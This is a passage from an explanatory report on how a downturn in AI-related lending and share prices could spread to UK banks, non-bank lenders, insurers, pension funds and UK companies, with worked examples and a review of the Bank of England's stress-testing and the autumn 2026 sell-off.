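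Project Jupiter, a planned data-centre campus in New Mexico, shows how such a problem can begin. Oracle's promise to lease it helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks in 2025. In summer 2026 the state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans. In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of *force majeure*, a legal term for events beyond a company's control that can temporarily excuse it from its obligations. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that Oracle was reserving its right to delay payments. The notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule.

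Investors sold bonds that finance other data centres with Oracle as a tenant, and the bonds' spreads rose sharply before falling part of the way back the same day. A bond fund manager told Peck that a company would not want to make lease payments on a building that did not yet exist. Oracle's ability to delay its rent is reassuring for people who own its bonds, but it is one of the main risks for a bank that has lent to the project.

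An SPV can be safer than some large companies if its tenant is financially strong enough. The Hyperion bonds got an A+ rating because of Meta's promises, several steps above Oracle's rating. A lender therefore needs to know who will pay the rent before it can judge where an SPV belongs in the order.

### Oracle

Oracle's established business in databases and other software brings in cash whether or not its AI data centres succeed. Unlike an SPV, Oracle can use that cash to support a struggling project. But it has much more debt relative to its cash flow than the other hyperscalers do.

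中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), published on 1 December, puts Oracle's total debt at $125.3 billion. In its first financial quarter (June to August), the company spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. It has also signed $288 billion of data-centre leases that have yet to start. Oracle needs outside money until its free cash flow turns positive, which managers expect in the second half of the 2028 financial year (December 2027 to May 2028).

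S&P rates Oracle BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. If S&P lowered the rating by one step, some funds that hold only investment-grade bonds might have to sell their Oracle bonds, and Oracle would have to borrow more from high-yield investors. Its bonds already trade as if it had been downgraded. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% on 4 December. That is slightly more than the average yield on high-yield bonds in mid-October.

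The rising cost of insuring Oracle's debt shows investors' growing concern. In its December 2025 report, quoted by The Edge Singapore, the Bank of England noted that the cost had roughly tripled since the end of July 2025, while spreads for US investment-grade companies had stayed steady. The cost has since tripled again. On the day before the Bank's November 2026 report, 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gave the price as 356 basis points, then a record.

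| Date | Yearly cost of five-year insurance |
|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | Under 40 basis points |
| Early December 2025 | About 120 basis points |
| 8 October 2026 | 261 basis points |
| 14 October 2026 | 288 basis points |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 basis points |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 basis points |

The latest price implies a rough chance of default. If a bond is worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the insurer pays out $60 for every $100 insured. With yearly payments of $3.85, the insurer breaks even if defaults occur in about 6.4% of years, or a little over one chance in four across five years. By the same method, CoreWeave's October price implies a five-year chance of default of more than one in two.

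These estimates are probably too high, because sellers of insurance want a profit as well as compensation for expected losses. The Edge Singapore also reports that sceptics buy insurance on Oracle to protect themselves against a general AI crash, which pushes up the price even if they have no view of Oracle itself. The rise in price is good evidence that investors are more worried, but it does not mean they expect Oracle to miss a payment soon.

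Credit rating agencies can be slow to change their ratings. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 against relying too heavily on ratings, after two US companies kept fairly stable ratings until shortly before they defaulted.

The latest rise in the cost of insuring Oracle's debt also shows how a shortfall at one company can affect another's debt. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after reports that OpenAI, an important customer, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Investors now had less reason to expect OpenAI to pay for all the computing power it had ordered, although Oracle had not missed a payment or lost the contract.

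Oracle has been looking for ways to borrow less itself. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was in talks with the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs about a separate company that would buy chips and lease them to Oracle. Nvidia's chips for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Oracle would still need enough revenue to make the lease payments.

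### The cash-rich hyperscalers

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay their lenders from their older businesses, which gives them time to adjust. If AI revenue falls short, they can stop ordering chips and starting new buildings, although they must still honour the contracts they have signed.

Higher spreads cost them little. A rise of 15 basis points adds $15 million a year to the interest on $10 billion of new bonds, while Oracle's rise of 178 basis points would add $178 million. Investors have still become more careful. In September, buyers of highly rated bonds were cautious about AI companies' new issues but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*. In October, KSL reported that the cost of insuring the debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia had reached record levels, though far below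 Oracle's.

SpaceX is closer to Oracle than to these four, although the Bank apparently counted it as a hyperscaler in November. Rating agencies put it in the BBB range, and the cost of insuring its debt rose from about 110 basis points in June to 197 on 8 October.

The four strongest companies therefore look unlikely to miss a payment, even if AI earns much less than they hope. They are more likely to cut their spending, which would protect their own lenders but reduce revenue for the chipmakers, developers and neoclouds that had borrowed in the expectation of further orders.

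## How losses could reach UK banks and non-bank lenders

A UK bank can lose money on a data centre in Texas even if it didn't lend to the developer. It may have lent to a fund that financed the project, or to an investor who agreed to cover another bank's losses on it. The size of the UK bank's loss depends on how much others must lose before it does.

### Direct loans to AI companies and data centres

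When a bank lends directly to a developer, the developer's owners take the first loss. Suppose a developer builds a £1 billion data centre with £250 million from its owners and £750 million from banks. If the developer defaults and the banks sell the building for £600 million, the owners lose their £250 million and the banks lose £150 million, a fifth of their loan. If the deal included junior lenders or a guarantor, they would absorb some of the banks' loss.

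Banks usually split large loans between them. The 20 or so banks behind Project Jupiter, for example, lent an average of about $900 million each. Splitting loans limits what a bank can lose on one failed project, but it helps less if AI revenue falls everywhere, because a bank with small shares of the loans to 20 data centres could lose money on all of them.

In its July 2026 chapter on AI, the Bank of England gave no total for UK banks' lending to AI companies or data centres. The Federal Reserve's estimate for the largest US banks does not show how exposed British banks are. The Bank warned that financial firms may struggle to know their own full exposure because AI companies raise money from many sources, some of them opaque.

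It also told firms to check whether investments they treat as unrelated might now fall in value together. For example, a bank might treat loans to an electricity company and a data centre as separate risks, even though the company built its new power station to supply that data centre.

### Loans to private credit funds

Many private credit funds lend out money borrowed from a bank as well as their investors' money, because they can charge companies more interest than they pay the bank.

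A hypothetical fund has made $100 of loans, using $60 from investors and $40 borrowed from a bank. The bank has the first claim on whatever the loans bring in.

| Loss on the fund's loans | Investors have left | Bank gets back | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $50 | $40 | 0 |
| $30 | $30 | $40 | 0 |
| $60 | 0 | $40 | 0 |
| $70 | 0 | $30 | $10 |

The bank loses money only if the fund loses more than 60% of its loans' value. If the fund recovered 40% of what defaulting companies owed it, the bank would get its money back even if every borrower defaulted.

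The bank can also act long before that. Suppose its agreement limits the fund's debt to half the value of its loans. After a $30 loss, the fund owes $40 against loans worth $70, or 57%. It has to sell $10 of loans and use the money to repay the bank, which leaves $30 of debt against $60 of loans. The bank is safer, but the fund has nothing to lend to new customers, and its sales may push down the price of similar loans.

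Borrowing elsewhere in the chain makes the 60% cushion less reliable. If the companies that borrowed from the fund have a lot of debt, a smaller fall in the value of their buildings and equipment is enough to cause losses on the fund's loans. The table assumes that lenders can recover only what those assets are worth.

| Borrowers' assets | Borrowers' debts | Fund loses if assets fall by more than | Bank loses if assets fall by more than |
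|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 to the fund | 50% | 80% |
| $125 | $100 to the fund | 20% | 68% |
| $250 | $100 to lenders with a prior claim, $100 to the fund | 20% | 44% |

The bank has much less protection when the fund's borrowers have $250 of assets and $200 of debt than when they have $125 and $100, because other lenders are repaid before the fund. Debt is 80% of assets in both cases. A 44% fall in value would be extreme for most buildings, but AI chips with a six-year life could lose more than that in three years. A bank that lends to a fund that finances chips therefore needs the fund's borrowers to repay quickly.

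The fund's investors may have borrowed too. Suppose they borrowed $30 of their $60 from a bank that can claim only their stake in the fund. After a $50 loss on the fund's loans, that stake is worth $10, so the investors' bank loses $20, even though the fund can still repay its own $40 loan in full. A bank that made both loans would start to lose money once the fund's loans had fallen 30% in value, rather than 60%.

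In July the Bank said that private markets used leverage extensively, including "leverage on leverage". But when the Bank collected information from 17 large managers of private equity and private credit funds, about half the funds appeared to borrow little or nothing against their assets. All of those funds had some UK investments, so the finding may not apply to funds that specialise in US data centres.

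The arithmetic also holds only if the fund's loans exist and nobody else has a claim on them. Market Financial Solutions, a non-bank mortgage lender, defaulted in February 2026 amid allegations of fraud. Some UK banks had financed it, and their losses helped push up the major UK banks' bad-loan charges in the first quarter.

Two US companies, First Brands and Tricolor, failed in 2025. That December, the Bank of England said their lenders had not fully known how much the companies owed, and that the collateral for some loans was reportedly misrepresented or fraudulent. In the invented example, if only $50 of the fund's reported $100 of loans were genuine, a 20% loss on those $50 of loans would use up all the bank's protection.

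These three failures were unrelated to AI, but they show that banks can misjudge their protection when they lend against assets that another company has chosen and checked.

### Credit lines that banks must honour

A bank may also have promised money that the borrower hasn't yet taken. Suppose a developer has a £500 million credit line and normally uses £100 million of it. If bond investors stop buying its debt, it might draw the other £400 million to keep building. If it then defaults and repays only 60% of what it owes, the bank loses £200 million, compared with £40 million if the developer had drawn only its usual £100 million.

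The developer's owners still take the first loss, but the bank has more at risk than it had when the developer was healthy. Banks can usually refuse to lend once a borrower has broken a covenant, so a worried borrower has a reason to draw the money early. Many companies did this in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted bond markets.

Most of the private equity and private credit funds in the Bank's July data use another kind of credit line, called a *subscription line*. Investors in these funds promise money at the start and pay it in when the manager finds something to finance. A bank lends against those promises so the fund can complete a deal before the investors' cash arrives.

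The investors have to pay when the fund calls for their money. The bank loses money only if some of them fail to pay and the fund cannot cover the gap from its other investors or its assets. Subscription lines are therefore fairly safe while the investors are financially strong. But in a severe downturn, a pension fund might have to raise the cash just after its other investments had fallen in value, perhaps by selling bonds into a weak market.

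### Significant risk transfers

A bank can keep a group of loans and make regular payments to investors who agree to cover losses on them, usually up to a limit. This is called a *significant risk transfer* (SRT), and the regulator then lets the bank hold less capital against those loans.

Suppose a bank has £1 billion of loans and an investor covers the first £80 million of losses. If the loans lose £50 million, the investor pays all of it. If they lose £100 million, the investor pays £80 million and the bank pays £20 million.

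In most UK deals the lending bank has kept the loans on its own books, and in all of those the investor has handed over its money at the start, according to the Bank of England. The lending bank therefore doesn't have to collect £80 million from the investor during a crisis. Some UK firms are now considering deals in which the investor gives only a guarantee, so the protection would depend on the investor's ability to pay.

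The investor may have borrowed even the money it paid at the start from a bank. Suppose it borrowed £50 million of its £80 million from the same bank and has no other assets. Amounts in the table are in millions of pounds.

| | Investor uses its own money | Investor borrows £50 million from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the bank's loans | 100 | 100 |
| Investor's money covers | 80 | 80 |
| Bank's loss on those loans | 20 | 20 |
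| Bank's loss on its loan to the investor | 0 | 50 |
| Bank's total loss | 20 | 70 |

The bank would start to lose money when the losses on its loans passed £30 million, because the investor put in only £30 million of its own money. If a different bank had lent the £50 million, the first bank would lose only £20 million, but the two banks together would still lose £70 million.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, wrote to banks in April 2025 about how they finance SRT investors. In July 2026 the Bank repeated the PRA's warning that risk that leaves the banking system may return through banks' lending to these investors.

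SRTs are still small compared with UK banking as a whole. The major UK banks had transferred risk on about 4% of their loans, although some use SRTs much more than others and annual issuance has more than doubled since 2017. Most of the loans are to large companies, but the deals now also cover project finance, which funds many data centres. The Bank's July figures do not separate AI loans from the rest. The deal that Spain's BBVA is reportedly considering for its data-centre loans would work in much the same way.

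An SRT can also put a bank under strain without a large loss. The protection may expire before the loans do, and the bank then has to find investors to renew it. Those investors are a small group, mostly in Europe and the United States. If they had lost money on AI, they might refuse or charge much more. Without the protection, the bank would need extra capital for loans it already had, and it might free up that capital by lending less to other customers.

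### How much UK banks have at stake

In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 March, Bailey (2026) estimated UK banks' exposure to private market funds and to highly indebted companies backed by financial investors, such as private equity firms, at £173 billion. This is the closest published figure to a total. It equals 8% of what UK banks have committed to lend across their wholesale business, which serves companies and financial institutions.

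The £173 billion includes lending to funds that own property, infrastructure and young companies, and much of this lending is probably unrelated to AI. It leaves out ordinary bank loans to AI companies that such funds don't back, including most hyperscalers. UK banks' exposure to AI could therefore be far below £173 billion, or above it.

A 5% loss on the whole amount would be about £8.7 billion. The major UK banks returned £7.7 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so together they could probably absorb such a loss from earnings within a year. The loss would be more dangerous if one or two banks held most of the bad loans.

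UK banks' links with non-bank lenders are also growing. The Bank reported in July that major UK banks' loans and other non-derivative exposures to non-bank financial institutions had grown by 5% in a year. Much of this exposure is senior or otherwise protected, but banks may not see how many of their loans depend on the same companies.

### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Non-bank lenders can cause harm even if every bank is repaid in full. The effects of a loss depend on who bears it and whether they can withdraw their money.

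| Lender | Who usually loses first | When investors or members can take money out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended private credit fund | Its investors | When the fund repays them over its life |
| Private credit fund that allows withdrawals | Its investors | Usually each quarter, up to a limit |
| Bond fund | Its investors | Often daily |
| Life insurer | Its shareholders | People receiving annuities cannot withdraw |
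| Pension fund with guaranteed pensions | The employer, if there is a shortfall | Mostly at retirement |
| Pension fund without guarantees | Its members | Mostly at retirement |

Most private credit funds are closed-ended, so investors cannot force them to sell loans by withdrawing their money. In the Bank's data from the 17 managers, just under a quarter of UK private credit, by value, was in funds or accounts that let investors withdraw periodically.

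Recent trouble has mainly affected US business development companies that sell shares to wealthy individuals and do not trade on a stock exchange. They generally offer to buy back up to 5% of the fund's shares every quarter. If investors ask to redeem 15%, each gets a third of what they requested and has to ask again later for the rest. If everyone wanted to leave and the fund paid out the full 5% each quarter, about 81% of the original money would still be in the fund after a year.

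The limit protects the fund's bank as well as the investors who stay. In the example with $60 from investors and $40 from a bank, suppose the fund pays departing investors from loan repayments. After a year of withdrawals at the 5% limit, investors would have about $49 left in the fund, which would hold about $89 of loans. The bank's cushion would have shrunk from 60% to 55%. Without a limit, investors could take out $40 at once and leave the bank with a cushion of about 33%.

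But limits on withdrawals can also encourage investors to withdraw. An investor who expects a queue next quarter has a reason to ask for their money now, even if they don't need it and think the fund is sound. The Bank said in July that the limits had largely worked as intended but could have this effect.

Infrequent valuation adds to investors' incentive to withdraw. The fund's manager estimates the value of its loans using models and the prices of similar public debt. If a fund reports that its loans are worth $100 million when buyers would pay only $90 million, investors who own 5% of the fund can leave with $5 million, which is $500,000 more than their share is worth. The remaining investors bear that loss, which grows with each quarter's withdrawals until the manager lowers the reported value.

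Managers may have trouble recognising a bad loan because the borrower has not yet missed a payment. A lender can give a struggling company more time to pay, or let it add the interest to its debt instead of paying in cash. A company that owes £100 million at 12% a year and pays no cash interest owes about £125 million after two years. The extra time may save a data centre that opens late and then finds tenants, but it makes the eventual loss bigger if the tenants never come.

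The Bank of England described these US funds as relatively small in total. The greater danger is that investors take the funds' problems as a sign of trouble in other private credit funds and stop committing money to those too.

### Insurers and pension funds as lenders to AI

Life insurers are better suited to making long loans than most other lenders. An insurer that has promised to pay annuities for 30 years doesn't need its money back next quarter, so it can hold a data-centre bond through a fall in price. It loses money only if the borrower fails to pay in full, or if the insurer has to sell the bond while its price is low. A sharp fall in the borrower's credit rating can still hurt the insurer, because it may then need more capital.

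UK rules also reward insurers for lending long term. Under the *matching adjustment*, an insurer whose long-term assets closely match its future payments can place a lower value on those payments, which frees capital. Reforms to the adjustment have made direct investment in private credit and structured debt more attractive to insurers.

UK life insurers' exposure to these assets was modest in July 2026, according to the Bank, but some planned to increase it. US private capital firms had recently bought two large UK life insurers, which may speed up that increase. The Bank gave no figure for UK insurers' lending to AI companies. The Fed has found that life insurers hold some of data-centre developers' riskier debt. If UK insurers copy that strategy, AI-related assets could make up a larger share of their holdings.

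A UK insurer can also be exposed indirectly through *funded reinsurance*, in which it pays another insurer (the reinsurer), often abroad, to take over some of its pension promises. The reinsurer sets aside assets as security. Suppose a UK insurer passes on £1 billion of promises, backed by £1.05 billion of assets that include £300 million of data-centre loans. If those loans lose 30% of their value and the reinsurer then fails, the UK insurer takes back £1 billion of promises but only £960 million of assets, and has to fill the £40 million gap with its own capital.

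This is most likely to happen when private loans are already falling in value, because those losses could cause the reinsurer to fail. The PRA concluded that its rules did not properly reflect the risks, and it proposed changes in April 2026. Its 2025 stress test of life insurers, which Bailey cites, included a case where insurers had to take back assets and promises from a reinsurer. The test found that the sector could withstand a severe financial market shock. The result is a better guide to insurers' current position than to their future one, because they may hold more private credit by the next test.

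Pension funds rarely have to repay many members at once, but they can be exposed to AI in several ways. A fund might own hyperscaler bonds, have money in a private credit fund that lends to developers, and cover a bank's losses through an SRT. The fund can lose money on these investments even if no bank does. The employer then has to help make up any shortfall if the pensions are guaranteed, and members retire with less if they aren't.

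### Bond funds and forced sales

Bond funds hold many of the AI bonds that companies sell to the public. The funds' investors bear any losses directly, and many can withdraw daily, although a fund may need longer to sell its bonds at a good price. As with private credit, investors who leave early may get more money back than those who wait.

A manager who needs cash quickly tends to sell whatever can be sold at the smallest loss. That could be the bonds of a British supermarket rather than those of a troubled neocloud. The supermarket's bonds would then fall in price and its next loan would cost more, even though the company had nothing to do with AI.

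Funds worldwide that invest mainly in sterling corporate bonds held about £85 billion in October 2025, according to a summary in the Bank's July report. That figure roughly indicates the size of the funds that could react to withdrawals in the UK market, but it does not measure AI bonds, most of which are in dollars.

In December 2025 the Bank of England said that a lasting fall in AI share prices could spread to corporate bonds and raise funding costs for UK banks, which also sell bonds. Banks might pass these higher costs on to households and businesses even if they had no bad AI loans.

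### How UK companies could lose a lender

A private credit fund that loses money on AI can harm a British company by declining to renew the company's loan, even if the fund repays its bank in full and never defaults.

About 70% of private-market finance for the UK comes from abroad. UK assets make up only about a fifth of the holdings in the funds that the 17 managers reported to the Bank in 2026. If such a fund lost heavily on a US data centre, its investors might withdraw money or refuse to back the manager's next fund, leaving the manager with less to lend in Britain.

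Companies that use private credit may not be able to borrow from a bank instead. The 17 managers reported lending to about 440 UK companies. Around 60% of the profitable ones earned less than £50 million a year before interest, tax and certain other costs. The median UK company that the managers financed or owned had debt of about six times its yearly earnings.

Suppose a company earns £20 million a year and owes a fund £120 million. When the loan falls due, the fund has stopped lending, and a cautious bank offers only three times earnings, or £60 million. The owners have to find the other £60 million or sell the business. The company may cut investment and jobs to save cash, even though its sales have not changed.

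This would probably happen gradually, because only about 5% of the companies' private credit debt was due by the end of 2027, while half was due by 2030. Banks could replace some of the lending in the meantime, and they were still increasing their loans to large companies in the first half of 2026. But some banks had begun to examine their private-market lending more closely after the recent failures, so they might become more cautious at the same time as the funds.

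Losses could significantly affect employment, because companies backed by private equity employ more than two million people in the UK, about a tenth of the private-sector workforce. Many of these companies rely on private credit or similar loans. The Bank therefore studies whether companies can still get finance in a crisis, as well as whether banks survive it.

### The private markets exploratory scenario

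In December 2025 the Bank launched a *system-wide exploratory scenario* for private markets with the Financial Conduct Authority, the Pensions Regulator and others. The Bank says it wants to learn how banks and non-bank lenders would behave in a downturn, and whether their reactions would make it worse. For example, a fund might plan to survive by borrowing from its bank, while the bank plans to cut its lending to funds.

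Forty-six institutions are taking part voluntarily. They include banks, insurers, pension funds, managers of bonds and tradable loans, and 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds. These 17 have in recent years accounted for about half of UK private credit activity and a third of private equity buyouts that rely on heavy borrowing. 信報財經新聞 names Apollo, Blackstone, KKR, BlackRock and Fidelity International among the participants.

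The Bank set out the hypothetical crisis in June 2026. It begins with a break-up of world trade (Lyon, *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, 2026). Over five years, UK inflation rises, the economy shrinks by 4% and the Bank raises interest rates to 7% (Alternative Credit Investor, *Bank of England reveals stress test for private markets*, 2026). UK shares fall by 35%, and spreads on loans to heavily indebted companies widen by four percentage points.

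The assumed conditions would strain private credit. Suppose a company earns £20 million a year and has £120 million of floating-rate debt. If its interest rate rose by four percentage points, it would pay an extra £4.8 million a year, almost a quarter of its earnings.

The exercise has two rounds. In the first, each participant works out its losses and says how it would respond. The Bank combines the answers to see, for instance, whether too many firms plan to sell the same loans. It then gives participants feedback, and they respond again in the second round. The Bank will publish only combined results because it is studying the whole market rather than judging individual firms.

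The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank would publish initial information in July and more later in the year. The July information described the companies and funds in the market before the stress, including their debts, withdrawal terms and use of bank credit, but did not show how they would respond to it. The Bank said it would share interim findings after the first round and expected to publish the final report in the first half of 2027.

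The exercise only partly tests AI lending. Its scenario includes AI-related shocks, according to 信報財經新聞, so participants have to consider how AI affects the companies they finance. For example, a software company that AI has made less competitive might have trouble repaying a private loan. Information technology is among the five largest industries for both private credit and private equity in the UK.

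But the exercise concentrates on finance for UK companies. It leaves out infrastructure, commercial property, venture capital and lending against assets other than company loans, which cover many of the ways investors finance data centres and chips. A UK pension fund's stake in a Louisiana data centre would probably fall outside it. When the Bank announced the exercise, it said the work was "not focused on AI exposures".

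Good results would therefore be a good sign for UK companies' access to finance, but would show little about losses on AI infrastructure. By October 2026 the Bank was considering a separate stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

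## How a fall in AI share prices could spread, and the Bank's estimate of the damage

A fall in AI share prices could hurt the UK even if every AI company paid its debts. Investors who bought the shares with borrowed money may need cash quickly and may raise it by selling other assets, such as UK government bonds.

### From a lower forecast to a lower share price

A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn and how much they will pay for each pound of those earnings. Suppose investors expect a company to earn £10 a share next year and will pay 30 times that, or £300, for a share. Sales then disappoint, and investors cut their forecast to £9. They also expect slower growth in later years, so they will pay only 24 times earnings. The share price falls to £216, a drop of 28%, although the profit forecast fell by only 10%.

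AI shares are especially sensitive to this because so much of their value comes from expected profits that are years away. The ECB wrote in November 2026 that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

One way to judge whether shares are expensive is to compare their price with their average earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. If shares cost 40 times those earnings, they earn 2.5% of their price each year. If government bonds yield 2% after inflation, shareholders get only half a percentage point extra for taking more risk. In July 2026 the Bank of England found that this extra return on the S&P 500 was falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. Without the 30 shares most affected by AI, it was still around its lowest since 2007.

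Ten-year earnings can make a fast-growing company look expensive, because they include years when it earned far less. The Bank therefore repeated the comparison using forecasts of earnings three years ahead, and the extra return was still low by historical standards. This is better evidence that shares were expensive, because the forecasts include the growth that analysts expect. If the forecasts are too high, shares were even more expensive.

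### How much of the market depends on AI

AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 in July, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 accounted for about half the value of the world's listed shares, so US-listed AI companies were worth roughly a quarter of the global market. Someone with £10,000 in a fund that tracks world shares had about £2,500 in these companies. If their shares fell by 40% and nothing else changed, the saver would lose £1,000.

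The July share is slightly higher than the 44% that Bank staff gave in October 2025, but the two figures cover different companies. The staff counted 30 companies, while the July figure is for a group based on the holdings of AI-focused investment funds. The Bank expected large share offerings to increase this concentration. Anthropic has since sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

UK share indices contain far fewer AI companies. The Bank expects most of the harm to the UK to come through global markets, which affect what British companies pay to raise money.

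### From a demand for cash to a sale of gilts

Hedge funds borrow from *prime brokers*, which are usually parts of large banks. A prime broker holds the fund's shares as security and carries out its trades. It also requires the fund to keep a minimum amount of its own money in the shares. If falling prices take the fund below that minimum, the broker makes a *margin call*, a demand for more cash or security.

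In an invented example, a fund buys £200 million of AI shares with £100 million of its own money and £100 million borrowed from a prime broker. The broker requires the fund's own money to be at least 40% of the shares' value. The fund also owns £1 billion of gilts, for which it borrowed £980 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of pounds.

| Fall in share prices | Value of shares | Fund's own money in them | Cash the broker demands | Gilts sold to raise that cash |
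|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 160 | 60 | 4 | 200 |
| 30% | 140 | 40 | 16 | 800 |

The last column is so large because most of the money from selling the gilts goes to the lender that financed them. Only 2% of their value belongs to the fund, so it must sell £50 of gilts to free £1 of cash.

After a 30% fall, the fund could instead sell £40 million of its shares and repay the broker. But the shares are falling, and other funds may be selling them too. Selling £800 million of gilts might cost the fund very little, because the gilt market is normally large and calm. If many funds sell gilts, though, gilt prices fall, and funds that borrowed against gilts also face margin calls.

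Brokers can make this worse by raising their minimums to protect themselves. If the broker in the example raised its minimum from 40% to 50% after shares had fallen by 20%, it would demand £20 million instead of £4 million. The fund would have to sell all its gilts to pay.

The broker loses money only if the shares fall too far before it can sell them. In the example it has a wide margin, because the shares would have to halve. The margin is less dependable when several funds own the same shares, since their brokers may all try to sell at once. Archegos's brokers did so in 2021, and one of them, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, lost about $5.5 billion.

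### How much hedge funds had borrowed

In July the Bank reported that hedge funds' balances with prime brokers for share trading had risen by about 40% worldwide in a year, to a record. Part of the increase may reflect higher share prices, because a fund that keeps its leverage constant borrows more as its holdings gain value. But the funds had also concentrated their positions in fewer industries, including semiconductors. An index of US-listed chip companies had risen by 97% since the start of the year.

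The Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (2026), which Bailey gave at the July press conference, described a rise in both margin loans and *synthetic leverage* from UK banks to hedge funds. With synthetic leverage, a fund signs a contract with a bank to receive any gain on a share and pay for any loss, without buying the share. The bank often holds the share to cover its side of the contract. If the share price falls and the fund cannot pay, the bank bears the loss on the share it holds.

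Hedge funds borrow against gilts mainly through *repo*, which works like a short loan secured on the bond. The fund sells a gilt and promises to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. In November 2025 this borrowing was close to £100 billion. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reported that this was the most since the Bank began tracking it in 2017. A few funds, most managed from the United States, had done most of the borrowing and had to renew it very often, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. If lenders refused to renew, the funds might have to sell gilts at whatever price they could get.

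The Bank of England reported in July that hedge funds had cut their gilt repo borrowing by about 40% by mid-April. Their gilt sales made prices more volatile after war broke out in the Middle East, but the market absorbed the sales. In November the Bank said that hedge funds' net repo borrowing had fallen slightly further since July, but their leverage was still high by historical standards.

Small investors also use leverage, through exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that promise a multiple of an index's daily return. Suppose investors put $100 into an ETF that promises twice the return, so it holds $200 of exposure to shares. If the index falls by 5%, the exposure drops to $190 and the investors' money to $90. Twice $90 is $180, so the ETF sells $10 of shares by the end of the day to restore the ratio. After a 5% rise, it would buy $10.

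In July these ETFs held about $200 billion in the United States, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary share ETFs. If all $200 billion were investors' money in funds like the one in the example, a 5% fall would lead to about $20 billion of sales in a day. That is small relative to the whole market, but the Bank found that much of the recent growth was in ETFs that hold AI shares, so the selling would be concentrated in those shares.

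### The share price fall of autumn 2026

The first large falls came in the week to 16 October, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5% and the S&P 500 lost 1.9%, as EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026) reported. Investors' worries about the borrowing behind AI data centres were already affecting shares.

Hedge funds cut their technology holdings that week at the fastest pace in at least ten years, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash tech exposure at fastest pace in a decade*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* reported that by early November the funds had reversed, in just five trading days, all their net purchases of AI shares since the start of 2025.

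EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026) reports on US funds that use Goldman Sachs as a prime broker and bet on some shares rising and others falling. In the week to 6 November, their total positions fell from about 216% of their own capital to 207.5%, which still left them with plenty of leverage. A fund with $1 billion of capital would have cut its positions by about $87 million, or 4%, and kept more than $2 billion.

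In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had its biggest weekly fall since March 2020, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). On the Friday, it fell by 5.6% and the S&P 500 fell by 3.7%. This was the S&P 500's seventh daily fall in a row and took it into a correction, which usually means a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. The Nasdaq Composite's companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value over the week.

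Lower revenue forecasts and doubts about AI companies' profits were only part of the cause. Investors were also reacting to news about one very large company, Nvidia, whose shares fell by 14% that Friday after reports that US regulators were investigating its accounting. Anthropic's shares, which had risen by 17% on their first day of trading, fell by 8% on their second.

Prices had partly recovered by the time the Bank published its report on 26 November. They fell again on 4 December, when sharp drops in AI shares wiped out the US market's gains for the week (Choe, 2026, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*).

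### Why little of the fall spread

The Bank found that hedge funds had made the price moves larger by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. In the gilt market, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices stayed within its normal range. Dealers widen this gap when they fear being stuck with bonds they cannot resell.

IANS reports that prices also fell outside the AI industry, in metals, cryptocurrencies and emerging-market assets, and that the MSCI World share index fell 3.4% on 20 November. The Bank's finding is easier to reconcile with these falls if "limited" means that other markets kept working, with buyers available at reasonable prices and no wave of forced sales.

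Government bonds probably helped to contain the damage. Investors who sold shares that week were buying bonds, so any hedge fund that needed to sell bonds could find buyers. Worries in the bond market also eased as shares fell on 4 December, although a weak report on US jobs was the reason.

Timing may also have helped. Hedge funds began selling in mid-October, five weeks before the worst day, and had reduced their gilt borrowing well before that. The funds that sold early had fewer shares left to sell under pressure.

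On 10 November Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in London that the sell-off looked orderly and was not a pressing concern. She added that lower prices for AI companies' shares and debt were not necessarily worrying, according to 财闻's *英国央行副行长* (2026). She spoke before the worst week of the sell-off, but the Bank's report came after it and reached a similar conclusion about other markets, which makes the reassurance stronger.

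Even so, this was a moderate test. A correction of a little over 10% would cause no margin call in the invented example above. But large losses at a fund with few other assets might force it to sell bonds when nobody wanted to buy them. French government bond yields rose this autumn partly because hedge funds were cutting their leverage, so this kind of selling can affect a large European market.

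### What AI borrowing costs other borrowers

AI borrowing can also raise costs for other borrowers while share prices are still high, by pushing up government bond yields, companies' credit spreads or both.

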